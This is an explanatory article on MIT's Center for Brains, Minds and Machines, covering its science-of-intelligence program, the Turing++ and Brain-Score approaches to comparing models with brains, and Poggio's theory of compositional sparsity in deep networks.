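# The MIT Center for Brains, Minds and Machines and its science of intelligence

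## The center, its founding claim and its plan

The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) was a research center headquartered at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It ran from September 2013 to August 2025 with funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Its neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists came from several universities and studied how the brain produces intelligent behavior and how engineers might reproduce it in machines. They called their subject the science of intelligence to distinguish it from the usual aim of artificial intelligence (AI), which is to build machines that perform well whether or not they work as people do. Tomaso Poggio, a computational neuroscientist at MIT, founded the center and directed it, in later years with the neuroscientist James DiCarlo.

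CBMM's premise was that efforts to understand human intelligence and to build intelligent machines should be pursued together. Its backers stated this premise in stronger and weaker forms, and any judgment of the center's record depends on which form one uses.

According to MIT News' *Artificial-intelligence research revives its old ambitions*, the center began when Rafael Reif, then MIT's provost, asked the faculty for new visions. Poggio and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum responded with a program to combine research in brain and cognitive sciences with research in electrical engineering and computer science. MIT's School of Science paid for the program, and the MIT Intelligence Initiative opened in 2011 at a symposium for the university's 150th anniversary. CBMM grew out of the initiative. In September 2013 the NSF awarded the center $25 million over five years, as one of three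 new centers in its Science and Technology Centers program.

The celebrated AI systems of the day could each do little beyond one task. IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Apple's Siri answered spoken requests. "There is still no intelligent machine," Poggio told MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, in *$25 million for new center to study intelligence* (2013). He said ten years would not be enough to solve the problem, but the group had the expertise to "make a dent in it." In the award abstract, reproduced by the grants database Grantome, the applicants wrote that what they hoped for would take decades.

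The center started with 20 faculty members, ten from MIT and five from Harvard. The rest were at Cornell, Rockefeller, Stanford, the University of California at Los Angeles and the Allen Institute for Brain Science. Wellesley, Howard, Hunter College and two universities in Puerto Rico were affiliates, and the center had partners in Italy, Germany, Israel, India and Hong Kong. Its industrial partners included Google, Microsoft, IBM, Boston Dynamics, the driver-assistance company Mobileye and DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had not yet bought. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis became an advisor to the center.

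### Levels of understanding

The center took its idea of a good explanation from work that Poggio did in the 1970s with David Marr, a British neuroscientist at MIT. Marr and Poggio argued that understanding a complex system, such as a computer or a brain, requires explaining it at several levels. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarizes Marr's example of a cash register.

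The computational level describes what the machine does and why. The machine adds, and addition is the right operation because shoppers expect buying nothing to cost nothing, the order of the goods to make no difference to the total, and returning an item to cancel its price. The algorithm is the procedure for adding. A register may start with the rightmost digits and carry when their sum exceeds 9, so 27 plus 15 gives a 2 in the units column and a 1 to carry into the tens. The hardware level consists of the wires and transistors that perform these steps.

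The levels constrain one another only loosely. A cash register could also add 27 and 15 by counting up from 27 fifteen times, and it could be built with gears instead of transistors. So a wiring diagram alone is a poor guide to what the machine is for. Marr thought the same about neurons, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents his proposal as a direct response to researchers who hoped to explain vision by working up from neurons alone.

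Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, argued that it was time to stress the connections between the levels again. He traced the framework to a 1976 paper on the fly's visual system, in which he and Werner Reichardt held that findings at the higher levels help experimenters ask the right questions at the lower ones, and that one must study a nervous system at all levels simultaneously. This is a good part of the case for a center like CBMM, because if a theory of vision has to make predictions about behavior, algorithms and cells, the people who study those things should talk to each other.

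Poggio also added two levels above computation: learning and evolution. In his view, full understanding includes how a child comes to recognize objects and how evolution could have produced the child's learning algorithms. Two colleagues objected, and he printed their objections with the paper. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution is just one particular learning algorithm, in which case it would need no level of its own. Keith Nishihara thought that learning has a computation, an algorithm and a mechanism, just as vision does. Poggio acknowledged that their schemes might be more logical.

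The new level of learning created a difficulty for the center's founding claim. A year before the NSF award, Poggio observed that an engineer who knows how to train a machine to recognize objects can reproduce the ability without understanding which algorithms the machine ends up using. Engineers could therefore build capable machines without most of the explanation, though Poggio still held that a scientist needs every level. In the same paper, he described deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, as "likely to be just a distraction" for anyone trying to understand learning in the brain.

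### Four themes and a theory

The research under the award had four themes. One was how intelligence develops in children from the interplay of learning and innate structure. Another was the neural circuits that carry out intelligence. A third, integration, was meant to combine vision, language and motor skills, which most AI researchers then treated as separate problems. The fourth was social intelligence, the ability to make sense of other people. Poggio led a mathematical platform common to all four, called Enabling Theory. CBMM later reorganized the work into six thrusts, including theory.

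Patrick Winston, an MIT computer scientist who coordinated the center's research, liked to explain integration with three pictures. In the first, a man holds a glass to his lips, and people say he is drinking. In the second, he holds the glass a few inches farther forward, and people say he is making a toast. In the third, a cat turns up its head to catch drops from a faucet, and people say it is drinking. A program that sorted the pictures by appearance would group the two of the man, which look almost alike, and leave out the cat. People pair the cat with the drinking man "because it's the same story," as Winston put it.

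In Marr's terms, this example is about computation. It shows that a viewer has to work out who is doing what and why, but it doesn't specify an algorithm. An engineer could agree and still try to build such a system by training it on an enormous number of captioned pictures. The example is a good argument for combining vision with language and knowledge of how bodies behave, but it gives no particular reason to study the brain.

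Winston's case for studying development was more biological. Mammals that get too little visual stimulation in their first weeks never develop working eyesight, even when their eyes are healthy. He believed the same holds for intelligence generally, though this was conjecture, because the evidence he cited was only about eyesight. On this view, vision and language must work together from the beginning if the parts are to form a whole.

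### From people to machines

The center's mission statement, award abstract and leaders' talks together contain a theory of how the money would lead to better machines, which starts with people. Graduate students and postdocs funded by the center had joint advisors, preferably from different research areas. In *Our Vision*, the center told its members that it wanted collaborative projects rather than work confined to one participant's group. Every summer it ran a three-week course, Brains, Minds and Machines, at Woods Hole in Massachusetts. Students went to lectures and then carried out projects, usually outside their own specialty. One group set out to control a drone with electrical signals from the brain.

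The course has produced the most visible results of any part of the plan. In a video about its own record, CBMM (2025) said that about 300 candidates compete for some 30 places. Hundreds of students have taken the course, and many came back as teaching assistants and later as instructors. Others went into industry or launched startups. These accounts come from the center's supporters at a celebration, and a course that admits about one applicant in ten will have successful alumni almost regardless of what it teaches. Still, the plan called for people who could work comfortably in three fields, and the course evidently attracted them.

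These people were then to build models and test them against data from both brains and behavior. CBMM turned Poggio's demand for predictions at every level into a set of tests, called Turing++ questions, of whether a model interprets an image as people do and by similar internal steps.

The plan also included a step from models to principles, because researchers may build a model that matches the data without understanding why it works. Poggio (2022), in *Quest*, explained this step with a comparison that he credited to Winston. Someone who studies how birds fly may discover aerodynamics and go on to design airplanes, while someone who only copies a bird may build a small flying machine without knowing why it flies. Poggio admitted that the brain might have no equivalent of the double helix to discover. If there were principles, though, engineers could use them, and the mission statement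 ends with "an engineering practice based on that understanding."

A skeptic would object to the order of these steps. Poggio himself described the alternative, which is to forget about the brain, build the machines, and then possibly use them to find out how the brain works. He said DeepMind had more or less gone that way. If that route is faster, engineers will build the machines before researchers find the principles.

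### Necessary, useful or worth having anyway

How much that matters depends on how one reads the founding claim. The NSF put it strongly in its award announcement, *New center to better understand human intelligence, build smarter machines* (2013), where it wrote that to build truly smart machines, researchers "must understand how human intelligence emerges from brain activity." CBMM (2013) repeated the sentence on its website. On this reading, brain science is necessary, and a single machine with human-level intelligence built without drawing on it would disprove the claim.

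Poggio was more careful in 2013. He said researchers had learned a good deal about how brains produce intelligent behavior and could start applying it to the design of intelligent machines. This means that brain science is useful, a claim that has to be judged on its track record because a single counterexample cannot refute it. In 2022, he called the founding of the center a bet that understanding the brain was "first important in itself, and second, a path to AI." The path to AI had seemed plausible because reinforcement learning (learning from reward) and deep learning, which were both behind the great AI successes of the 2010s, had roots in neuroscience. The next breakthroughs might well have come from neuroscience too, but several did not. Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, do not come directly from neuroscience, and Poggio granted that engineering alone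 now looked likelier to succeed than it had ten years earlier.

David Siegel, a computer scientist who co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma and supported the center for years, thinks the knowledge is worth having whatever comes of it. "I don't care whether there are commercial applications for this quest," Siegel said in a January 2026 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The purpose was "to advance our understanding of ourselves." Siegel also hopes the work will advance AI, but his argument for funding it doesn't depend on that. No achievement of the AI industry could therefore count against the argument, but it also can't justify a promise of smarter machines.

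The center's own documents shift between these positions. The award abstract envisions a world that truly understands intelligence, which is Siegel's reason, but a few lines earlier the applicants promised practical benefits in medicine, education and manufacturing. "An engineering practice based on that understanding" sounds like a claim that the understanding is necessary, though strictly it rules out no other way of doing the engineering. Even the NSF, right after its "must," hoped that building intelligent machines would help people understand themselves, which puts the machines before the understanding. In that case brain science can hardly be a precondition for the machines, unless progress alternates between the two, which is probably what the writers had in mind.

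The ambiguity remains now that the center has ended. In *Brains, Minds and Machines Summer Course 2026*, a call for applications, Kreiman (2026) defines the problem of intelligence as how the brain produces intelligent behavior and how we may replicate it in machines. Kreiman writes that to solve it we will "need" to understand how intelligence emerges from neural circuits. This is a truism about explaining the brain, but applied to machines it repeats the NSF's strong claim. The wording is presumably old, since the text still gives Watson and Siri as examples of today's AI.

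The claim of necessity is easier to defend if the goal is human-*like* machines instead of human-level ones, as in Poggio's 2022 talk. He argued that there are infinitely many possible intelligences and that engineers are very unlikely to hit on ours by chance. But this is a smaller claim, since a machine could do everything people do in a different way. The argument also assumes that engineers search blindly, which isn't true of those who train models on human writing.

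### Renewal, closure and the Quest

The NSF reviewed the center and renewed it after five years. In *CBMM10* (2023), the opening speeches of the tenth-anniversary meeting by Poggio, Regalia and Huttenlocher, Phil Regalia of the NSF recalled the review and said, "Not every center survives." Grantome lists a total of $40,359,625 for the award, with a budget ending in August 2023. If the first phase used its full $25 million, about $15 million of that total went to the second. This is an inference from a running total, and the NSF may have added money later.

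By the anniversary, the center's investigators had published nearly 1,000 papers, and CBMM was merging into the MIT Quest for Intelligence, a program MIT announced in 2018 and later placed in its new college of computing. NSF funding ended on August 31, 2025, according to the MIT Quest for Intelligence. The center's public events stopped, but the summer course continues with help from donors. The course met in August 2025, the center's last month, and Kreiman announced the next session for August 7 to 28, 2026, with Poggio still among the directors.

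After a major gift from Siegel's family endowment, the Quest became the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence. DiCarlo, its director, takes a position closer to Siegel's than to the NSF's in 2013. "Fundamentally, we're not an AI effort," he said in the article on the renaming, and described the Quest as a human intelligence effort that uses the tools of engineering. He still expects it to produce useful tools for AI.

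## The Turing++ test: matching behavior and brain

CBMM needed a way to tell whether a model explained human intelligence or merely performed well. Poggio and Ethan Meyers, a statistician at Hampshire College, proposed one in *Turing++ Questions* (2016). They started from the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a person's. That test measures only behavior, and they wanted models to match people's brains as well.

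### One word, many problems

Poggio and Meyers thought that intelligence has no single definition. An ant colony behaves in complex ways, and Turing's wartime machines decoded German messages, but people can reasonably disagree about whether either is intelligent. This doesn't matter to engineers, who can build as many kinds of intelligent machine as they like, but scientists need a well-defined subject, so Poggio and Meyers restricted the word to human intelligence. The center would therefore look for performance that correlates with people's, including their mistakes, rather than for the highest score, and a machine could fail by performing too well.

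Even human intelligence seemed too broad for a single test. Poggio and Meyers expected it to consist of many problems, so they wrote of questions in the plural. Biology had turned out the same way, although biologists once wrote about "the problem of life" as if it had a single secret. Poggio and Meyers started with vision because neuroscientists had already tied some visual abilities to particular parts of the brain. People recognize objects with one part of the visual cortex and faces with a rather different part. Monkeys also share much of human vision, so researchers can record from single neurons while a monkey looks at pictures.

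The questions are about an image or a video. Given a photograph of a street market, a model should identify the objects and people, describe what the people are doing, determine whether they are friends or strangers, and predict what they will do next. In 2016, a deep network could find the faces but couldn't produce a story about a mother and her parents deciding where to have lunch. Today's AI systems describe such scenes fluently, so the behavioral part of the test rules out far fewer models than it did then.

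The "++" refers to two requirements that Poggio and Meyers added to Turing's test of behavior. A model's internal steps must agree with recordings from human and monkey brains, and its abilities must develop as children's do. In terms of Marr's levels, Turing's test covers only the computation, while CBMM's also covers the algorithm and the circuits.

### Why behavior was not enough

One of their worries was that a machine could fake human answers with a giant lookup table of what people usually do in similar situations. A literal table is unlikely to succeed, because even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions, far too many to list, and an examiner with new images would soon expose the trick. A more realistic fake would generalize from an enormous record of human responses, and its behavior alone might never expose it. Someone would then have to look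 inside the machine, which an engineer can do without referring to a brain.

Poggio and Meyers also pointed to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated conversation with simple tricks, such as turning a user's statements into questions. ELIZA fooled some people for a while, but they observed that such programs fail to match many aspects of human behavior, so a longer and more varied conversation would expose them.

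Their example of errors no person would make has the same weakness. Deep networks that recognize objects very well can also fail in simple ways that people never do. This difference is real, but researchers found it by looking at the networks' answers, so it is a reason to compare mistakes as well as accuracy.

Poggio and Meyers made a better argument at the end of the paper, where they wrote that without data from all levels there are too few constraints for a unique solution. Many algorithms give the same answers, as with the cash register, and brain recordings can help decide which one people use. Which one people use matters little to someone who only wants a capable machine. Poggio and Meyers partly conceded this when they wrote that their efforts "likely would not produce the most effective AI programs today." They assumed that programs of this kind would eventually reach human-level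 intelligence once they could learn and interact, an assumption the test cannot check.

### Who is there?

Poggio and Meyers considered face identification the question closest to being answered at every level. Psychologists have measured how well people tell faces apart. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, shows which patches of human cortex respond to faces. Macaque monkeys have a similar network of patches, where researchers can record from individual neurons.

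Three of the macaque patches suggest a sequence of steps. A neuron in the patch called ML responds to a particular face seen from a particular angle. In AL, a neuron that responds to a face turned to the left is likely to respond to the same face turned equally far to the right. Neurons in AM respond to a particular person, and their responses depend much less on the angle.

A model therefore needs a stage for each patch. Early units should distinguish both the person and the view, middle units should respond alike to mirror-image views, and late units should identify the person from almost any angle. The model should also have difficulty with the same faces that people do and predict how neurons in each patch respond to the same pictures.

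The middle stage shows what brain data can contribute. An engineer could build an excellent face recognizer that went straight from views to identities. Its lack of mirror symmetry would not lower its score on any test of accuracy, but it would be wrong as an account of the macaque brain. However, the single-neuron data come from monkeys and much of the behavioral data from people, so a model that fits both is a model of human face recognition only if the two species recognize faces in much the same way.

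In September 2015, CBMM held a workshop on this one question. According to Poggio and Meyers, some models already identified faces well and had stages that corresponded to the patches. But they said the models did not yet closely match human performance or individual neurons.

### Scoring a match

To score a model, researchers show the same images to an animal and to the model. Using most of the images, they fit a linear regression, which predicts a neuron's response from a weighted sum of the activity of the model's units. They then use it to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images. The raw score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses, where 1 is perfect.

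No model can be expected to reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds somewhat differently each time the animal sees the same picture. Researchers estimate the highest possible correlation, called the ceiling, by showing each picture repeatedly and comparing one half of the recordings with the other. They then divide the model's correlation by the ceiling to get its score. For a hypothetical correlation of 0.45 and ceiling of 0.90, the score is 0.50.

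Some researchers also square the ratio, which gives the share of the predictable variation that the model accounts for. In sample output from Brain-Score, a platform for such comparisons, a raw correlation of 0.225 divided by a ceiling of 0.816 gives a ratio of 0.276, which is squared to produce a score of 0.076. Under this rule, the invented model above would score 0.25 instead of 0.50. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

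### Brain-Score and its 2024 competition

Brain-Score began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project with DiCarlo at MIT. Schrimpf and colleagues argued in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (2020) that a good model should explain many experimental findings at once and that no single laboratory could collect them all. Researchers therefore contribute data to a shared platform, and anyone can submit a model to be scored against dozens of datasets.

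Brain-Score does much of what Poggio and Meyers asked for. It tests behavior by checking whether models and primates confuse the same objects, and it tests physiology by predicting neural responses. As *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) explains, it also checks whether single units in a model have the same spread of response properties as neurons in the corresponding brain area, which is similar to looking for mirror-symmetric units in AL. But its vision tests focus on object recognition, so they leave out most of the questions about the street market, and they don't cover child development.

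Brain-Score's first competition, in 2022, rewarded models, and the entries predicted the existing benchmarks reasonably well. For the 2024 competition, Brain-Score (2024) instead offered a $10,000 prize pool for new benchmarks on which the leading models did worst. One track was for behavior and another for neural activity in the ventral stream, the pathway primates use to recognize objects. It runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

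The competition "identified significant gaps" in how well models capture the ventral stream, according to the MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Report to the President* (2025), which does not quantify them. A contest that rewards low scores will nearly always produce them, so the result reveals little about how models do on a typical test. It does show that success on the established benchmarks fails to carry over to some new ones. A benchmark can also be too easy to satisfy. The MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Brain-Score* page lists an August 2026 paper by Marin Dujmović and colleagues on Gestalt perception, the way people see separate parts as a whole. According to its title, networks that do well on Brain-Score's own Gestalt benchmark "do not support human-like Gestalt processing."

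### Do better models match the brain better?

For a while, networks that recognized objects more accurately also predicted neurons' responses better, so progress in engineering seemed to bring progress in neuroscience. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) found in *Brain-Score* that this link weakened once networks reached about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. Some smaller networks were more brain-like than many of the most accurate ones.

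Those networks differed in many ways, so it was hard to tell which differences mattered. For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 models under controlled conditions, varying the architecture, the size and the number of training images. They scored each model on how well it matched recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT and on how closely its mistakes resembled those of primates. For V4 and IT, they used 2,560 images and recordings from 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT.

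The two kinds of match came apart. With C for training compute in units of 10^13 operations, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted these curves:

- Neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)
- Behavioral score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

As C grows, the last term of each formula shrinks toward zero, so the neural score levels off at 0.48, about half the maximum, while the behavioral score keeps rising toward 1. But each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 13 percent of the remaining behavioral gap, and by this formula a behavioral score of 0.9 would take around 10^32 operations. Gokce and Schrimpf warned that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested, so perfect behavioral alignment is an extrapolation.

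The plateau in the neural score is better supported. It appeared across architectures and when models learned from unlabeled images. Adding data helped more than adding parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Convolutional networks, whose design was partly inspired by the visual system, matched the brain fairly well before any training, but the other architectures caught up once they had enough data.

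Most of those models were small by industry standards. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) studied much larger ones at Meta in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels, on up to 1.7 billion images and compared them with fMRI recordings from eight people. Larger models matched the brain better, but a roughly 50-fold increase in size, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, raised the average correlation only from 0.096 to 0.107. These are raw correlations averaged over many small regions, some of which the model hardly predicts, so their low level matters less than the small gain.

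Raugel and colleagues also report some of the few findings here on development. During training, their models came to match early visual areas first and the prefrontal cortex much later. The areas they matched last are also those that expand most between infancy and adulthood. This suggests a possible parallel with children, but the researchers compared the models with adult brains and anatomical maps, and did not test whether children acquire visual abilities in the same order.

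The MIT Quest for Intelligence reports that the internal activity of large language models predicts responses in the brain's language areas well enough for researchers to influence those areas from outside the skull. Its researchers also found that AI models write longer chains of reasoning on problems that take people longer to solve. Both findings are encouraging signs of similarity between models and people, but neither shows that the similarity grows as models improve.

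In vision at least, a model's capability and its similarity to the brain are now largely unrelated. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) argues this point. It counts against the center's hope that science and engineering would advance together, but supports CBMM's view that engineers working alone will not arrive at an explanation of the brain.

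### Prediction and explanation

Even a model that reached a perfect score might explain very little. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald (2026), Brown University's student newspaper. Poggio's plan allowed for this problem by making the search for principles a separate step after modeling.

The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on models that learn to predict brain activity from vast amounts of recordings. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes one such model as a "digital twin" of human neural activity on which scientists can test theories without human subjects. In November 2026, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether such models will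 also help explain the brain and whether an explanation has to include the body, a matter The Transmitter called "far from settled."

Regression is part of the difficulty. It can combine thousands of units in whatever mixture best predicts a neuron, so a model that predicts well may contain the right information but organize it quite differently from the brain. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) reports that, with regression, standard vision models predicted three visual pathways about equally well, with correlations of 0.180 for the ventral stream, 0.179 for the lateral and 0.232 for the dorsal. An untrained network reached about half of each figure. For the same models and brains, a stricter measure that does not allow free mixing of signals gave 0.187 for the ventral stream but only 0.047 and 0.058 for the other two.

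Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, replied to such doubts by proposing a clearer standard. Brains differ from one another, so no model should have to resemble a brain more closely than another brain does. In their test, researchers measure the differences between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds that it is no further from the animals than they are from each other. A complete model must also meet this standard for behavior.

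This changes how to interpret the plateau at 0.48. Gokce and Schrimpf measured models against the maximum possible score, while Feather and colleagues compare them with the score of another animal's brain, which is usually lower. Suppose a model scores 0.50 and a second monkey's brain, used as if it were a model, scores 0.55 (both numbers are invented). The model then reaches half the maximum but 91 percent of the second monkey's score. Feather and colleagues report about 90 percent for macaque IT, including on recordings that Gokce and Schrimpf also used. So models may have stopped improving on these benchmarks partly because there is little left to gain. In a frontal area of the monkey brain, however, the best models still score far below another monkey's brain.

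The test has its own weakness, since a model passes when researchers fail to detect a difference. With only a few monkeys, they may miss even a large one. Researchers also choose the measure of similarity, and a lenient measure makes passing easy. Feather and colleagues recommend the strictest measure that suits the scientific question, but *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) notes little consensus on the correct method. The paper proposes comparing a model with a brain using only the kind of mapping that researchers need to match one animal's brain to another's.

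*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of a stricter standard by comparing 47 vision models with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched about 1,000 short videos. Very different models tied for the top, including V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting missing parts of videos; CLIP, which learns to match pictures to captions; and a model that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions. On linear prediction, the best models matched or beat the agreement between one person's brain and another's.

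The researchers then looked at relations between brain areas. Activity in one person's V1 predicts some areas of another person's brain well and others poorly, and this profile is much the same from person to person. A model of V1 should have the same profile. No model matched the profile as closely as people's brains matched each other, and the V-JEPA models, which had the highest scores on the ordinary measures, did poorly for most areas. Höfling and colleagues concluded that a high score may be enough to make a model useful for predicting brain activity, but that claiming it computes as the brain does requires stronger evidence. This seems right, and it applies to most scores on Brain-Score.

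Researchers are now looking for that evidence in several ways. One is to reverse the prediction and test how well neurons predict the model's units, which can reveal when a model does a great deal that the brain does not. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) combines the two directions into one score, 2FR / (F + R), where F is the forward score and R the reverse. For example, hypothetical scores of 0.50 forward and 0.20 in reverse give a combined score of 0.29, which is closer to the lower of the two.

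Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, prefers to test models with specially designed images. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), he explains that ordinary images of digits cannot distinguish between good models, because all of them classify the digits correctly. His group and others therefore design images that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and then ask people what they see. At most one of the two models can match a given person's answer. This test, like the errors that Poggio and Meyers worried about, concerns behavior, and it can rule out a model without any brain recording.

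In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Mariya Toneva (2026) accepts that engineers did not build AI models to explain the brain, but proposes that researchers alter and observe them as biologists do fruit flies or mice. Researchers can change a network in ways that would be unethical in a person, then test whether it still matches the brain. A prediction score can then be the starting point for an experiment on why the model and the brain agree.

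## The search for principles shared by brains and machines

In CBMM's later years, Poggio worked more and more on the search for principles, the step that was supposed to follow modeling. He wanted mathematical statements that explain why a system can learn at all, and he hoped they would hold for both brains and computers.

In a 2026 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio*, Poggio said that he has always preferred to have a theory of a method before applying it, and that this had sometimes held him back. By about 2003 he had a fairly complete theory of shallow networks, which have a single layer of units between input and output. The theory gave no reason to use more layers, although the visual cortex has several. Poggio noted this puzzle in a review that year and felt stuck until he could solve it, while engineers went ahead with deep networks anyway.

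### Volta and Maxwell

Poggio compares the present state of AI to a period in the history of electricity. Alessandro Volta invented the battery, the first source of continuous current, in 1800, but James Clerk Maxwell did not produce his theory of electromagnetism until 1864. *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (Poggio and Gabrieli, 2026) places AI somewhere between the two, with useful devices but no theory. Poggio and Gabrieli doubt that engineers can keep relying on intuition and brute force, and they think people need a theory to build AI they can trust.

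Poggio himself acknowledges a problem with comparing a theory of learning to Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. In the decades between Volta and Maxwell, people built motors, generators and telegraph lines without knowing what electricity was, and AI might likewise flourish for decades without a theory. Poggio answers that radio, television and radar came after Maxwell and depended on his work. Radio is his best example, because Maxwell's equations implied waves that nobody had yet produced, and tinkering with motors would hardly have led to them. A theory of learning would justify the comparison if it led engineers to a kind of machine they weren't already building.

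At CBMM's tenth-anniversary meeting in October 2023, Poggio asked a panel whether researchers should put more work into theory. According to the transcript from CBMM (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied, "I don't do theory," though he later added that he wasn't against it. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher at Caltech and Amazon, estimated that 50,000 very smart people were trying things out, and doubted that anyone could beat them "by pushing equations." He did credit theory with showing how to keep networks from overfitting, which means fitting the training examples too closely to handle new ones. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought neural networks were too complex for a theory as precise as those in physics. But he called less precise theory, such as how to adjust a network's settings as it grows, "obviously extremely useful."

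So the skeptics mostly doubted that theory would guide progress. Poggio replied with the story of Volta, and said he would be content with a few fundamental principles less precise than Maxwell's equations. His position is close to Sutskever's. Engineers before Maxwell had partial laws, such as Ohm's law for current, and a looser theory like Sutskever's may be AI's equivalent.

Siegel wanted a theory whether or not engineers need one. He said a model might predict the motion of the stars and people might still not understand what was going on. He also warned that anyone who works from data without a theory should be very careful about the data.

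In January 2026, the podcast's host asked Poggio how he could work on a theory while suggesting that AI might not need one. Poggio said he hoped there would be a theory, but that language models or their successors might develop it "instead of us," and people might not be able to understand it. An engineer could accept that if machines built on the theory worked, but a theory people couldn't understand would be no use to Siegel. Language models already have a small part in this work. Poggio's *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 as a co-author.

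Poggio also conceded that he had no good argument that theory will matter for AI as it did for electricity. Instead, he offered a wager like Blaise Pascal's, that it is better to bet on a long period in which people and machines work together than on an early takeover by superintelligence. The wager gives researchers a reason to keep working, but it doesn't make a theory more likely.

### The curse of dimensionality

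Poggio's main candidate for a principle came out of his old puzzle about layers. A program that recognizes objects computes a function whose inputs are the pixels of an image. One way to approximate such a function is to divide the range of each input into ten steps and store an answer for every combination. One input requires 10 answers, two require 100, and eight require 100 million. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has about 1,000 inputs and would require about 10^1,000 answers. Poggio often compares this with the number of protons in the universe, which is only about 10^80. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

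A smooth function can be filled in from fewer points because it changes gently. A shallow network needs on the order of e^(−d/m) units, where d is the number of inputs, m is the smoothness (roughly, how many times one can differentiate the function and still get bounded values) and e is the permitted error. With 1,000 inputs, it would need impractically many units even for a very smooth function. Deep networks handle images with far more inputs, so the functions they learn must have some special structure.

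Poggio thinks this structure is compositional sparsity. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) defines a function as compositionally sparse if it can be built from simpler functions that each take only a small, fixed number of inputs. The number of these simpler functions may grow only polynomially with d, for example as d^2 or d^3.

For example, one can compute the product of eight numbers by multiplying them in pairs, multiplying the four results in pairs, and then multiplying the last two. These steps form a binary tree of seven two-input functions in three layers. A binary tree with d inputs has d − 1 such functions.

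A deep network with the same wiring as the tree can approximate each small function separately. Each has two inputs and needs on the order of e^(−2/m) units, so the whole network needs about (d − 1) × e^(−2/m). For eight inputs, a smoothness of 1 and an error of 0.1, the two formulas give:

- Shallow network: 0.1^(−8) = 100,000,000 units
- Deep network: 7 × 0.1^(−2) = 700 units

These figures ignore constants, including how much small errors can grow as they pass up the tree. The important difference is that d is an exponent in the shallow network's figure but only a multiplier in the deep network's. With 16 inputs, the shallow network would need 10^16 units and the deep one 1,500.

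The figure for shallow networks is a worst case. A tiny shallow network can easily compute some functions of eight inputs, such as their sum. The figure for deep networks applies only if the network starts with the right wiring.

### Why every efficient program has this form

Poggio argues that every function a computer can compute efficiently is compositionally sparse, which would make the property of broad interest. Here "efficiently" means in a time that grows polynomially with the length of the input and the number of digits of precision.

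His argument uses the Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape according to a fixed table of rules. If one writes the tape as a row of squares, then adds a row below showing the tape after each step, the result is a grid. Each square in a new row depends only on a few squares just above it and on the machine's internal state, so it is a simple function of a few others. The grid has polynomially many squares because an efficient program takes polynomially many steps.

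Computer scientists have long known how to turn such a grid into a circuit of logic gates with at most three inputs each. Poggio then replaces every gate with a tiny neural network that performs the same operation. This produces a deep, sparsely connected network that computes the original function to the chosen precision.

The network is in effect a diagram of the program running, so drawing it would require already having the program. Engineers use machine learning when they don't have the program, so they have to find the network by training on examples.

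### What training can find

Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by the cryptographers Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, which implies that no efficient method can learn every circuit of modest size from examples of its inputs and outputs. The result assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as modern cryptography requires.

Parity is a simple function that gradient descent, the standard training method, fails to learn. Suppose an input has 40 bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of bits in a secret group of 20 are 1. The function is compositionally sparse, since it can be computed in steps that each combine two bits. But flipping any bit in the group flips the answer, so someone who sees 19 of the 20 still has only an even chance of guessing it. Gradient descent makes many small changes to a network, each in the direction that reduces its error. A network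 that has found most of the group does no better than one that has found none of it, so the error can't guide these changes toward the right group, and there are about 138 billion possible groups. Someone who knew that the function was a parity could find the group from a few dozen examples by solving linear equations, so the difficulty comes from the training method.

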